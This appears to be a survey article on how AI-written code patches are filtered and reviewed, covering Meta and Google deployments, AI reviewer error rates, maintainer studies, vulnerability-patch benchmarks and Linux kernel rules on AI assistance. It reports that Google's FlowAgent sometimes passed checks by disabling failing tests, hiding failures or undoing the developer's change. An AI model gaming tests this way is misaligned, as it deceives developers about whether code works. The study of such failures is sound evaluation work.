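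Most of that loss comes from abstention. The agent solved 47 of the bugs in at least one of its 20 attempts, and abstention rejected about 30 of these. The abstention step was more likely to accept long reports that mentioned specific code, so people who write brief reports would get less help. Adding validation loses few solved bugs at first, partly because the agent has made many attempts at each bug, so the filter can discard some of the bad ones and still leave a good one.

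Cambronero and colleagues also measured how often validation alone hides good patches. If the agent produced one successful patch for a bug, the developer would see it 54% of the time when any "yes" was enough, 36% with the top-quarter rule, and 16% with the top-tenth rule, the strictest setting.

As at Meta, the model's rejections were less informative than their accuracy suggests: 91% of the patches it rejected were failures, but so were 81% of all the patches it reviewed. The model rejected 58% of the failing patches when it read the specification, but only 7% when it read the full log of the agent's work instead. The team suspects that seeing an attempt can persuade the model that it succeeded. Meta gives its human reviewers a similar log to help them understand the patch, and it would be useful to know whether reading it has the same effect on them.

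A specification can contain the same mistake as the agent's patch. One bug report requested a change to how an app displayed numbers in a particular case. The agent changed the display everywhere, and the specification also omitted the restriction, so the patch passed even the top-tenth filter.

Validation helped less when a bug came with a good test. Google tried it on 50 bugs found by automated checking tools, each with a test that reproduced the fault. Half of the patches that passed this test were acceptable. The strictest filter with a specification raised the share to 62%, but a developer who looked at four unfiltered patches would have found an acceptable one 74% of the time. For bugs like these, showing the developer a short list may be better than filtering strictly, if the developer can recognise the right patch.

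### Two and a half million failing changes

Google's largest published deployment filters mainly on other grounds. *Catching Developers in the Flow* (Ziftci, Greene and colleagues, 2026) describes FlowAgent, which has run across the company since October 2025 and tries to repair tests broken by a change a developer is still working on. The table follows these changes from the failing test to the accepted fix.

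| Stage | Changes |
|---|---|
| Had failing tests | 2,567,829 |
| FlowAgent attempted a repair | 781,874 |
| It found a fix that passed the tests | 421,818 |
| It posted the fix | 295,508 |
| The developer opened the fix | 65,069 |
| The developer applied it | 28,554 |

FlowAgent skipped 70% of the changes at the start. Its rules exclude changes made by automated tools, changes of more than 1,000 lines, and tests that were already failing or fail unpredictably. Later it dropped 126,310 finished fixes, more than four times as many as developers applied, because the developer had edited or submitted the change in the meantime. Ziftci and colleagues accept that some of these fixes were still relevant but worried about confusing people and causing conflicts with newer edits.

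None of these rules checks whether a fix is correct. The only check for that is whether the tests pass, and FlowAgent can edit the tests. Some of its fixes made the system ignore the failing test. Another wrapped a test's check in code that hid the failure, and others undid the developer's change. Three experienced developers examined its fixes for 195 failures and judged 131 (67%) correct. Ziftci and colleagues are now adding a step to catch fixes that remove tests or undo the developer's work. The Meta engineer's example suggests that this step will occasionally hide a correct patch, though it will probably remove many more bad ones.

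The number of fixes that developers applied is a poor measure of the fixes' quality, because developers do much of the filtering themselves, often without looking at the code. They never opened 78% of the posted fixes. Some who opened a correct fix typed in the change themselves because they preferred a slightly different style. One developer debugged a problem by hand and then found that the right fix had already been posted.

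### Attention, trust and practice

Every team says it filters patches partly to save developers' time. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) describes a Meta tool that writes patches in response to reviewers' comments. In a trial, reviewers spent significantly longer on a change when they could see these patches. Meta solved this by collapsing the patches for reviewers while still showing them to the change's author, who had to make the fix. A tool can therefore save people's attention by hiding a patch behind a click instead of discarding it.

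Meta has since gone further and removed the human reviewer from some decisions. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes RADAR, which can merge routine changes written by bots if they pass a set of rules, a risk score and a review by a language model. A person can still reject the change during a short delay, which puts RADAR at level 6 on the scale of Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens. Meta has relaxed the risk limit from the safest 25% of changes to the safest 50%. Developers later reverted RADAR-reviewed changes at a third of the rate of other changes. But RADAR selects changes because they look safe, so we can't tell from this comparison what a human reviewer would have added.

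There is much less evidence about trust. Maddila and colleagues and both Google teams say that bad patches make developers trust a tool less, which is plausible. Several of the nine Google developers who volunteered for interviews complained about fixes that disabled tests or undid their work. But none of the teams compared developers' trust under strict and loose filtering. More trust would also have a drawback if it led developers to check patches less.

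None of them measured whether filtering leaves reviewers out of practice at spotting wrong patches, either. This may not matter much yet at the success rates in Google's experiment. About half of the patches would be wrong even with the strictest filter, so reviewers would have good reason to stay alert. The risk should grow as tools improve and wrong patches become rare.

The remaining wrong patches may also be harder to spot, because they have passed the tests and a model's review. Google's results for bugs with good tests suggest this. Validation helped little with the two most common types of these bugs, and the team suspects that wrong patches that pass a good test are harder for the model to assess. A person could have the same difficulty, and would have seen fewer wrong patches to learn from.

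## How AI reviewers and project maintainers judge patches that pass the tests

A developer deciding whether to accept a patch that passes the tests may also have an AI reviewer's verdict. Meta's judge, an early example, accepted 61% of the patches that engineers found unacceptable. The share of wrong patches that a reviewer accepts is its false success rate. To measure it, researchers need patches that pass a project's tests but fail a stricter check.

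### Writing tests that catch more wrong patches

Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, built such a check for the 500 bugs in SWE-bench Verified. They started from the official fix for each bug, the patch that the project's developers merged. A language model wrote new tests from the bug report and this fix, then added tests for nearby lines that the new tests had not run. Next, the model made altered versions of the fix that still passed the original tests. It wrote another test whenever a broken version also passed the new tests, and loosened any new test that a harmless version failed.

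The researchers ran the new tests on 11,041 patches from 30 leading coding agents, all of which had passed the original tests. The new tests rejected 2,184 of them, or about 20%. The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%. The researchers read 100 of the rejected patches and found faulty logic in 47. Another 35 handled the main case but missed others.

In one example, Django had to pass a database password to another program, which accepts only text. The official fix converts the password to text first, but 25 of the agents' patches do not. The original tests used only text passwords, so those patches passed until a new test used a number as the password. Whether these patches are wrong is debatable, because the request, as Yu and colleagues summarise it, was only to change how Django starts the other program.

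Tests derived from one fix can also reject a good patch that works differently. Yu and colleagues inspected the tests for all 500 bugs by hand and found that 53 had tests that required details of the official fix. They corrected these tests before calculating the results above.

### Ninety Django patches and three Claude models

Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, used the stronger tests to evaluate AI reviewers. They selected 90 agent-written Django patches that had passed the original tests. At first they labelled the 60 patches that failed the stronger tests as wrong and the 30 that passed as correct.

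After collecting the reviews, the three researchers rechecked every label against seven written rules. Language models applied the rules, the researchers each checked 30 patches, and Shen ruled on the proposed changes. Eight labels changed from wrong to correct, mostly because the failing test checked a detail that the bug report did not specify, such as the wording of a message. Three changed from correct to wrong because the official fix handled some input that the patch did not. This left 55 wrong patches and 35 correct ones.

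Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 each reviewed every patch at low, medium and high effort, a setting that controls how much work the model does before it answers. They had the bug report and the patched code, and could run commands and write their own tests. They could not see the official fix or the tests used to label the patches. Their instructions were to fail a patch only for an unmet requirement or a functional defect that mattered, not for poor style.

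| Model and effort | Wrong patches accepted, of 55 | Correct patches rejected, of 35 | Average cost per review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus, low | 37 (67%) | 2 (6%) | $0.044 |
| Opus, medium | 26 (47%) | 2 (6%) | $0.095 |
| Opus, high | 25 (45%) | 2 (6%) | $0.120 |
| Sonnet, low | 36 (65%) | 2 (6%) | $0.023 |
| Sonnet, medium | 33 (60%) | 3 (9%) | $0.027 |
| Sonnet, high | 27 (49%) | 3 (9%) | $0.047 |
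| Haiku, low | 43 (78%) | 2 (6%) | $0.002 |
| Haiku, medium | 35 (64%) | 7 (20%) | $0.004 |
| Haiku, high | 28 (51%) | 4 (11%) | $0.008 |

More effort helped every model, although for Sonnet the difference between low and high effort narrowly missed statistical significance. At high effort, Opus caught 13 wrong patches that it had accepted at low effort, and accepted one that it had caught at low effort. Most of this gain was already present at medium effort. At low effort, Opus sometimes answered without any reasoning, and it accepted the patch each time.

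Relabelling the patches after seeing the verdicts could have favoured the reviewers. Under the original labels, Opus at high effort accepted 55% of the wrong patches instead of 45%, but the conclusions about effort were the same. The researchers registered their plan in advance only for Opus, so the results for the other two models are more tentative.

Given these error rates, a "pass" from Opus adds only modest evidence that a patch is correct. The researchers found that the stronger tests reject about 17 of every 100 Django patches that pass the original ones. At high effort, Opus would catch about nine of those 17 but also reject about five of the 83 correct patches. Correct patches would then make up 91% of those accepted, up from 83%. About a third of the patches Opus rejected would be correct, so a "fail" would not prove that a patch is wrong.

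Shen develops Trust My Bot, a product that runs an AI review each time a developer uploads code, and Zhang is also a member of the project. But a false success rate of at least 45% reflects poorly on such a product, and the researchers conclude that no setting is a strong safeguard.

### Wrong patches or strict tests

The study's main weakness is that some of the "wrong" patches may be acceptable. Claude Opus 5.5 judged whether each bug report required the behaviour that the failing test checked. It judged that the behaviour was required for only six of the 55 wrong patches, not required for 32, and unclear for 14. The other three had no failing test to assess.

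At high effort, Opus accepted one of the six patches that broke a clear requirement and 17 of the 32 that may not have broken any. Excluding those 32 leaves 23 wrong patches. Opus accepted 13 of them at low effort and eight at high effort. The exclusion lowers its false success rate at high effort to 35%, though 23 patches are too few to confirm that higher effort helps. Opus itself judged which patches broke a requirement, and nobody checked its judgments, so it may have excused defects that it also tends to overlook as a reviewer.

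The written reviews were often more informative than the verdicts. The three models accepted wrong patches 290 times, and in 111 of those reviews the feedback described the defect that made the patch wrong. The model may have treated the defect as outside the scope of the bug report or underestimated its importance. The "pass" verdict alone gave no warning of the defect, so reading the feedback could have changed a developer's decision.

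Likewise, most of the 27 rejections of correct patches had some basis. In 18, the model identified a real defect that the official fix shares, and in one it described a defect that does not occur. Language models also classified these rejections, again without human checks.

Opus had also memorised many of the official fixes. Given only the bug reports, it reproduced 67% of the changed lines that the reports did not contain. This did not seem to help it as a reviewer. At high effort, it accepted 57% of wrong patches for bugs whose fix it had fully memorised, compared with 31% for other bugs. It may have accepted patches because they resembled the memorised fix, or those bugs may have been harder to review. A model cannot have memorised the fix for a new bug in private code, so its error rates there could be different.

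### Reviewers that reject too much

Other experiments have found the opposite problem, with AI reviewers rejecting correct code. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, gave five models more than 700 short programming tasks, each with a correct and a faulty solution, and asked whether the code met the description. On one set of tasks, GPT-4o rejected 26% of the correct solutions when it had to answer only yes or no, and 73% when it also had to explain its answer and propose a fix. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the newest model they tested, the rate rose from 26% to 36% on the same tasks.

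Several differences could explain the contrast with the Django results. Jin and Chen's models could not run the code to check their suspicions. The Claude 5.5 models could, and they reproduced the problem in 216 of their 232 rejections. The Django patches had also passed a real project's tests, which had presumably removed the more obvious mistakes. Asking a model to propose a fix may also encourage it to find something to fix, so a developer needs to know how a tool prompts its reviewer before deciding how seriously to take a rejection.

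A patch's description can also influence the reviewer. *Measuring and Exploiting Confirmation Bias in LLM-Assisted Security Code Review* (Mitropoulos, Alexopoulos and colleagues, 2026) found that older models detected fewer security flaws when a change came with a favourable description, and that hiding the description reversed most of this decline. Shen and colleagues withheld the coding agents' messages from reviewers, so their results do not include this effect.

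### What four maintainers refused

The research organisation METR (2026) had four active maintainers, who decide what their projects merge, review 296 AI-written pull requests. They came from three projects in the SWE-bench Verified benchmark: two from scikit-learn (a machine-learning library), one from Sphinx (a documentation generator) and one from pytest (a testing tool). The main analysis covers 265 pull requests that had passed the benchmark's hidden tests. The newest of the five models that wrote the patches was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025.

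The maintainers reviewed each pull request on GitHub and either accepted it or asked for changes, giving their main reason. METR did not tell them which patches came from AI, though some may have guessed from the style. They could not run the tests, but METR told them the patches had passed an automated check. METR also asked them to overlook missing tests, which made the AI-written patches easier to accept.

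As a comparison, the maintainers reviewed 47 patches that people had written and the projects had already merged. They approved only 68% of these. METR treats the other refusals as noise, since the projects had once considered these patches good enough, and adjusts each model's results accordingly:

$$\text{adjusted approval rate}=\frac{\text{raw approval rate}}{0.68}$$

A model with a raw approval rate of 34% would therefore have an adjusted rate of 50%, half that of the human patches. These rates cover all of a model's attempts, and METR counts a patch that failed the hidden tests as rejected.

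On average, the raw approval rate was 34.9 percentage points below the benchmark score. The adjustment reduced the gap to 24.2 points. The two gaps imply that about 58% of the AI-written patches passed the hidden tests and that maintainers would have approved about 23%. Maintainers refused roughly three in five of the patches that passed, or about two in five after the adjustment. METR summarizes the result as roughly half of the passing patches not being merged.

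The approval rate is imprecise because the sample has only 47 human patches. The true rate could reasonably be anywhere from 54% to 80%, which would put the adjusted gap between about 15 and 29 points. Noise in the maintainers' decisions could therefore explain a good part of the difference between their judgment and the test results, but probably not all of it.

Maintainers rated about 85% of the human patches as at least 80% of the way to being mergeable, so many of their refusals of these patches seem to have concerned finishing touches. When METR applied this easier 80% standard to the AI-written patches, their adjusted scores were still only about half their benchmark scores.

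### Why human reviewers disagree

Google engineers also disagree about patches that pass the tests. In *Towards a Human-in-the-Loop Framework for Reliable Patch Evaluation* (Shi, Wei and colleagues, 2025), three of the researchers each wrote their own list of what a valid fix must do, then judged 52 such patches for five bugs. Their agreement was 0.31, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect.

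The lists caused much of this disagreement. When the researchers judged the patches again using a colleague's list, they often contradicted their own earlier verdicts. Three other engineers who all used the same agreed lists reached an agreement score of 0.66.

Three people judged a larger set of 115 patches using a shared list for each bug, and all three agreed on 81. Of the 34 disputes, 15 arose because someone overlooked an item on the list, nine were about unnecessary changes, and eight came from unclear wording. Only two were about whether the code worked. People may therefore reject different patches because they want different things from a fix, even when they agree about what the code does.

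Shi and colleagues also gave the lists to a model judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro. It accepted 22 of the 71 patches that the raters finally agreed were invalid, a false success rate of 31%. The rate was 17% when the raters had been unanimous from the start and 56% when they had needed a discussion. The model's advice may therefore be least reliable when a developer is unsure about a patch and most wants help. The judge also had an advantage, because a model had drafted the lists from the known correct fix, which doesn't exist for a new bug, and people had then edited them.

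### Standards that no test checks

METR sorted the maintainers' refusals into three main groups: the patch did not solve the problem, it broke other code, or its quality was poor, for example because it was wordy or ignored the project's conventions. Claude Opus 4 passed more of the hidden tests than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but maintainers refused many of the additional patches for poor quality. GPT-5 did substantially worse on quality than the Anthropic models.

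Shen and colleagues' automated review misses many functional errors. Even if it caught them all, it would still pass patches that maintainers refuse for their quality, because the prompt excluded style. The stronger tests rejected about one in five test-passing patches, while METR's maintainers refused about three in five. The studies used different agents and mostly different projects, but functional errors of the kind those tests detect are unlikely to explain such a large difference.

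METR did not measure how often maintainers accepted wrong patches that passed the hidden tests, so its results do not show that maintainers would catch the wrong patches that AI reviewers miss. The nearest evidence comes from 31 patches, for 27 bugs, that had failed the hidden tests. Maintainers approved a failing patch for only one of the bugs, and METR attributes that case to an overly strict test. But these patches were not a random sample, and a patch that fails ordinary tests is probably easier to recognise as wrong than one that passes.

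*Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a maintainer's standard that doesn't concern the program's current behavior. Maintainers wrote the benchmark's conditions for merging a change. One task was to create a function for printing warnings and use it throughout a project. For a warning several lines long, Claude Opus 4.8 used the new function for the first line and sent the rest directly to the error output. The user sees the same message either way. But if someone later changed the function to send warnings elsewhere, only the first line would go there, so the patch fails the maintainer's rules.

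Some refusals may be more a matter of taste. Simon Ritter, a software executive quoted in LeadDev's *AI-generated code passes far more automated tests than human* (2026), argues that good code style "comes down to the maintainer's opinion". A contributor still has to satisfy the maintainer to get a patch merged, and the maintainer will have to work with the code afterward.

### Newer models and real projects

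The models in METR's study are now old. By September 2026, the best score on SWE-bench Verified was 97%, according to Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026). Vals AI has stopped running the benchmark on new models. METR found weak evidence that maintainers' approval was rising more slowly than benchmark scores, but its study cannot show how large the gap is today. In June 2026, Opus 4.8 scored 34.3% on FrontierCode's main set, the highest of the models tested. That set contains the benchmark's 100 harder tasks. Cognition, which created FrontierCode, sells its own coding agent.

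METR also gave each model only one attempt, whereas a developer can normally respond to a reviewer's comments. This may partly explain why agents do better in real projects. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025) reports that projects accepted 83.8% of agent-written pull requests, compared with 91.0% of those written by people. Of the accepted agent-written pull requests, 54.9% had a single commit, meaning that nobody revised the code after submitting it. Most refusals had little to do with flaws in the code. For example, another developer had already made the change, or the pull request was too large.

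An accepted pull request may not have had a careful human review. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) found in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* that most AI-generated pull requests on GitHub received no review. AI agents dominated the reviews that did take place, and the people involved often gave instructions to an agent instead of assessing the code themselves.

When people do review such code, many want more than a passing test, as Rahman and colleagues found in their survey. Reviewers' technical reasons for stopping a review, however, were largely the same for AI-written and human-written pull requests. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), another survey, asked reviewers how willing they would be to accept, without further explanation, a change that had passed its automated checks. They were less willing when AI had written it, for all eight kinds of change in the survey.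 The difference was largest for refactoring, which reorganises code without changing what it does. For this kind of change, 146 people rated the AI-written version lower than the human one, and 21 rated it higher. Passing tests can show that refactored code still works, but not that it has become easier to understand, which is usually the reason for refactoring it.

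## Vulnerability fixes and the load on open-source maintainers in 2026

A wrong patch for a vulnerability can do more harm than most wrong patches, because people who install it may believe they are safe. Maintainers also have less time to judge each patch, since they now receive vulnerability reports at a much higher rate. In Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026), Christopher Robinson of the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) estimated that a popular project used to get two or three bug reports a week. By March 2026, some projects were getting hundreds at once. Many of the senders could not answer maintainers' questions about the flaw they had reported, which suggests that an AI system had found it.

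GitHub lets researchers report vulnerabilities to a project privately, and *Private vulnerability reporting is reshaping open source security on GitHub* (Evans, 2026) describes record use of this channel. Volunteers do most of the security triage and patching for JavaScript software, according to *Newsletter #017* (Gascón, 2026). The OpenJS Foundation, which assigns official identifiers (CVEs) to vulnerabilities in JavaScript projects, stopped all security work from 17 September to 6 October to give people a rest. It still published 34 CVEs in September, more than in any earlier month.

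### Six complex vulnerabilities

Language models could reduce the load on maintainers by writing fixes as well as finding flaws. The password-manager company 1Password tested whether ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 could fix six vulnerabilities in open-source software such as the Linux kernel, the Chrome browser and the mail server Exim. It published the results in *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026). Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet explain in *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D* that they chose serious flaws whose official fixes changed several files, functions or paths through the code. All six became public between March and May 2026, so the models had probably not seen the fixes in training.

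Each model wrote 540 patches for each vulnerability. The researchers prepared nine prompts that differed in style, instructions and how accurately they described the flaw. They ran each prompt 20 times in each of three modes: a single attempt, repeated attempts with an automated check in between, and free exploration. This produced 6,480 patches. They excluded 400 attempts where the model seemed to have looked for the official fix.

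The two models that wrote the patches also graded them. Each patch received one grade from the model that wrote it, in a fresh session, and one from the other model. The published rates average the two grades.

By these grades, 26.0% of the patches closed the vulnerability without doing any harm. Another 20.1% closed it but changed the program's behavior in other ways, such as by rejecting valid input along with malicious input. The remaining 53.9% left the vulnerability open, introduced a new one, or did both.

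The success rate was 31% when the prompt correctly described the flaw and the fix, and 15% when it was wrong about the cause or the fix. A maintainer who passes a mistaken report to a model may therefore get a worse patch, and many current reports come from people who cannot explain them.

In more than a third of the patches that closed a vulnerability, the model had blocked the path to the dangerous code without removing the danger, which left the fix fragile. For example, Spring AI, a Java library for building AI applications, passed user input to a component that evaluates expressions and could be made to run an attacker's commands. Both models often added code to neutralise certain characters in the input. This may stop the attack in the bug report, but a different input could still reach the component. The correct fix replaces the component with a restricted version.

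### When checking takes as long as writing

An attempt cost an average of $2.11 with ChatGPT 5.5 and $2.81 with Opus 4.8, including the automated checks. These figures leave out the work of confirming that a patch is right, which may cost far more. In *Finding and Fixing Vulnerabilities Using AI*, Wheeler quotes Mierczuk and colleagues, who argue that judging a complex patch with confidence often takes at least as much understanding as writing a good one. Reviewers would then spend most of their time on patches they end up rejecting.

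A simple calculation shows why the success rate matters so much here. Suppose that checking one patch takes time *c*, writing a correct patch takes time *w*, and a share *p* of the generated patches are good. Someone who checks patches until they find a good one will need 1/*p* checks on average, so the model saves time only if

$$\frac{c}{p}<w$$

At a success rate of 26%, checking patches saves time only if checking one takes less than about a quarter of the time needed to write one. This estimate is too pessimistic because a reviewer who has worked out the flaw while reading the first patch can check the next one faster, but it is also based on the optimistic assumption that reviewers never make mistakes.

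The argument seems to rest more on the researchers' experience than on measurements of reviewers' time. It is less convincing for small bugs. The students in Eladawy and colleagues' experiment finished about five minutes sooner with a correct patch from a tool than with no suggestion, although some may have saved time by checking less. The argument also applies less to maintainers who already know the code, but there are few of them, and they are the ones receiving the reports.

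### Trail of Bits' reply

The security company Trail of Bits replied in September 2026 with a post called *1Password's AI patching benchmark is misleading*. According to Wheeler's summary, Trail of Bits objected that some prompts told the agents to apply the wrong fix, that some forbade testing, and that 1Password used only the models' default reasoning settings, although higher ones were available.

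In 1Password's figures, only 31% of patches were good even with correct guidance, so prompts with wrong instructions explain just a small part of the low average. 1Password defends those prompts as realistic because developers sometimes misdiagnose flaws.

The objections about testing and settings are stronger. *AI vulnerability patching has a grading problem* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a Northwestern University experiment in which telling agents how to build and test the code raised their success rate on C and C++ bugs by 20 percentage points. If a prompt can make that much difference, forbidding tests could make a capable model look much worse than it is. 1Password updated its write-up in October and accepted that its constraints may have limited the results, but it has not yet shown how the same models perform with stronger checks.

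Trail of Bits also counted the patches that blocked the supplied exploit, a working attack on the vulnerability. It left out cases where the agent appeared to have used the official fix. Of the remaining 3,067 patches, 2,634 (86%) blocked the exploit. 1Password had graded about twice as many patches, so the 86% and the 26% describe different sets.

They also measure different things. A blocked exploit shows that one particular attack no longer works. Counting blocked exploits does not test whether a variation would succeed, whether the program still accepts valid input, or whether the patch introduced another vulnerability. A Spring AI patch that neutralised only the characters in the supplied attack would still count as a success. Wheeler notes that Trail of Bits itself calls the figure far too generous as a measure of repair.

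The 26% is not a firm lower limit either, because it depends on grades from language models. These graders could compare a patch with the official fix, which the AI reviewers of the Django patches could not do, but they may still have failed some good patches and passed some bad ones.

Another weakness is the lack of a human success rate for comparison. flyingpenguin's *Disinformation Pushed by 1Password* points out that Mierczuk and colleagues' paper describes human fixes for two codebases, and that the first fix for each was defective. The Linux developers merged a fix with a counting error, and the developers of the web server freenginx released one that let a client crash the program. Two cases are too few to show how often people fail, but they make it unsafe to assume that a person would have done much better than 26% on flaws this hard.

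The people in this dispute are also connected. Hussain (2026), in *FLAWED's Flaws and What This Means for Industry Research*, notes that Trail of Bits was OpenAI's partner in Patch the Planet, a programme to fix open-source vulnerabilities with AI. The 1Password paper criticises two patches from that programme, and Trail of Bits was the most recent former employer of all its authors. Hussain, who used to work there too, also criticises the paper for faults including arithmetic errors and a failure to cite closely related research.

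### How strict tests change the success rate

Experiments with more vulnerabilities give higher success rates than 1Password's, but the rates depend heavily on what counts as a fix. The Northwestern researchers collected 112 security bugs from 84 projects, and the tests that each project's developers had added with the real fix. They gave the bugs to three generations of Claude models. PatchBench, a benchmark that Wheeler describes, covers vulnerabilities in C and C++ and checks that a patch does more than block one example input. Team Atlanta's *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* (2026) reports on 63 vulnerabilities from a set used to study an earlier AI security competition.

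| Account | Vulnerabilities or tasks | What counted as success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pogorelec | 112 | The crash stopped | About 90% for the newest model |
| Pogorelec | 112 | The developers' own tests passed | About 61% for the newest model |
| Wheeler, on PatchBench | 213 | The flaw was gone and the program still worked | 59% for the best agent |
| Team Atlanta | 63 | The patch was semantically correct | About 71% for the best set-ups |
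| 1Password | 6 | The flaw was gone, with no harmful changes | 26% on average |

The Northwestern results are the most useful here because they show, for the same bugs, both whether a patch stopped the crash and whether it passed the developers' tests. About a third of the patches that stopped the crash failed those tests. For one PHP bug, a patch can stop the crash by raising an error on any input that looks unusual, but this breaks calls that PHP should accept. PHP's existing tests don't catch the problem, and only the test written for the real fix does. A maintainer facing a new vulnerability has no such test unless someone writes it.

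Some of those failures may not have been the model's fault. In one case, an agent wrote a correct fix and its own test, but the test conflicted with the developers' test file, so the benchmark recorded a failure.

The low 1Password figure probably owes much to the choice of difficult flaws and to prompts that made the task harder. Models are also improving quickly. Team Atlanta's best result was about 45 correct patches for 63 vulnerabilities, compared with 33 for an agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 2025. But 67 of the 213 PatchBench tasks were not solved by any agent, so a maintainer cannot always get a good patch by asking several models.

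Wheeler's guide, written with other OpenSSF contributors, advises developers not to assume AI can correctly fix every vulnerability. It says AI is especially good at fixing flaws that need a change to one line or a few neighbouring lines, once someone has identified what needs fixing. It warns that an AI patch for a complex flaw may fix only a special case, add a new vulnerability or break something else. The guide limits this judgement to AI systems as of 2026 and recommends verifying each fix.

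### From thousands of findings to 99 reports

*Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot in which GitHub and its parent company, Microsoft, tried to do more of the checking before maintainers saw any findings. Using a system codenamed MDASH, they reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 private reports for six open-source projects (AutoGPT, Caddy, Express, FastMCP, ImageMagick and Netty).

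商傳媒's *開源維護者苦於抓漏 微軟攜手 GitHub 推修復建議試驗* (2026), a Taiwanese news report, describes how Microsoft's security model, MAI Cyber, scanned the code and GitHub Security Lab removed duplicate findings. Seven researchers at Microsoft's FORGE Lab then checked by hand that each remaining problem was real and worked out a specific fix, spending an average of about two days on each project. The maintainers received a private report with the proposed fix only after these steps.

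By 15 November, maintainers had fixed 55 of the 99 reported vulnerabilities and included 14 of the fixes in official releases. These numbers count vulnerabilities fixed, not proposed patches merged, so they do not measure how often maintainers used a proposed patch as written. Some maintainers may have changed the patch or written their own. Maintainers may still have been working on the other 44 vulnerabilities, so these are not necessarily refusals.

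The number of vulnerabilities fixed also depends on the definition of "fixed". Anthropic publishes a running count of the vulnerabilities it reports to projects, and calls one "patched upstream" only when the maintainers have released a fix. By that standard, the pilot's total in mid-November would be 14.

Maintainers spoke well of the reports. One from ImageMagick said it usually took 30 minutes to an hour to read and understand a security report before starting on a fix, and that reports with a checked suggestion were much more efficient. A Netty maintainer said the bottleneck was now maintainers' limited time to fix vulnerabilities, rather than finding them. At 30 minutes to an hour each, reading even 2,000 raw findings would take 1,000 to 2,000 hours, and the pilot spared the projects most of that reading.

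It is harder to say how much the proposed fixes themselves helped, because the maintainers also received fewer reports and could rely on the problems being real. No group received checked reports without a fix for comparison. There is also no public count of the real vulnerabilities that the filtering discarded, and the same gap makes it hard to judge the filters at Meta and Google.

FORGE Lab had also used MDASH on the Linux kernel. *Lessons from 59 Linux Kernel Bug Reports* (Zhang, 2026) lists 59 bug reports, 33 CVEs and 38 merged fixes. If each merged fix corresponds to one report, 64% of the reports led to a fix, close to the 56% of reported vulnerabilities that the six projects had fixed.

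### Who pays for the review

The pilot put seven specialists between the model and the maintainers, but most people who submit AI-written code have no such team. According to GitHub's *Welcome to Maintainer Month*, pull requests merged on the site nearly doubled in a year. One maintainer asked how much time to spend on a contribution when its sender had spent none.

Real projects accept agent-written pull requests far more often than METR's maintainers did, but a high acceptance rate does not mean that anyone checked the code. Duma and colleagues found that most such pull requests on GitHub get no review. When a pull request fixes a vulnerability, skipping the review exposes the program's users to any mistake in the fix, and they may not learn of it until an attacker finds it.

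Maintainers who review patches carefully can end up with most of the work, because a sender can produce another patch for a few dollars. The GitHub and Microsoft pilot moved some of that work back to the sender. A project can also use its rules to ask senders to do some of it.

### What a human sign-off certifies

At their 2025 Maintainers Summit, Linux kernel developers discussed where a tool's assistance ends and a person's responsibility begins, and Sasha Levin pushed for a documented position. It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026) reports the outcome: a human must be accountable for every patch, purely machine-generated submissions are unwelcome, and contributors should disclose their tools. The written rules arrived with Linux 7.0, though Levin had not committed to enforcing them.

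A person who submits a kernel patch adds a line that begins `Signed-off-by` and gives their name. The line certifies the Developer Certificate of Origin, in which, as halfbuilt's *linux kernel ai coding assistant attribution rules* explains, a person attests that they have the right to submit the code. The current Linux kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants* forbids AI agents to add this line because only humans can legally make the certification. The person who submits the patch must:

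- review all the AI-generated code
- ensure that it complies with the kernel's licence
- add their own sign-off
- take full responsibility for the contribution

The certificate covers the right to contribute the code, not whether it works, so someone could truthfully sign it for a plausible but wrong patch. The duty to review the patch comes from the separate rules on AI assistance, and the sign-off line doesn't show how thorough that review was. The sign-off does give the project a named person who must answer for the patch, whereas many senders of automated reports don't answer maintainers' questions.

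The Linux kernel's developers also introduced a provenance label. An earlier version of the kernel documentation asked contributors to add an `Assisted-by` line naming the AI tool and model version. In July 2026, Brauner (2026), in *coding-assistants*, shortened this to `Assisted-by: LLM`, arguing that naming a model advertised commercial software and added little useful information. The shorter label may also sway reviewers less, since students in Amsterdam switched to patches described as coming from a specialist tool even when that description was false.

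Under the current rules, an AI assistant that finds a bug must try to reproduce it, unless the bug is trivial, and stop if it turns out not to be real. The assistant must then write, build and test a fix, discard any fix that fails, and disclose what it could not test. According to the documentation, these rules exist because "maintainers currently waste too much time analyzing unverified reports and untested fixes." The assistant must never send anything itself, so a person reviews each patch and decides whether it goes to a maintainer.

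The documentation recommends writing the fix in the same session that found the bug, because the model still has the relevant context. This could improve the patch if the diagnosis is right, but the model may carry a wrong diagnosis into the fix. 1Password's 15% success rate with wrong information suggests that such a fix could often fail. Rerunning the reproducer may not reveal the mistake because, like Trail of Bits' count of blocked exploits, it only tests whether the patch stops known inputs. The person signing off and the maintainer deciding whether to merge the patch still have to consider other inputs and other parts of the program.

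## Coding products that run several attempts and let the user pick

Some coding products run the same request more than once and let the user choose among the results. Each result is a whole solution that may change many files, so the results can be much harder to compare than the small edits in most experiments with lists of patches. If the user then sends the chosen patch to a project's maintainer, the maintainer usually sees only that one.

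### Up to four attempts in Codex

OpenAI added "Best of N" to its coding agent Codex in June 2025, according to its *Codex changelog* (2026). The limit is four attempts per task, according to OpenAI's *Command line options*. Each attempt has its own agent and its own container, a sealed-off environment for running the project, according to Vaughan's *Codex Cloud Exec Best-of-N* (2026). The user previews each attempt's diff and applies one. Attempts by one model can still share a mistake, although Vaughan calls the results "genuinely independent", so four matching diffs are not strong evidence that a solution is correct.

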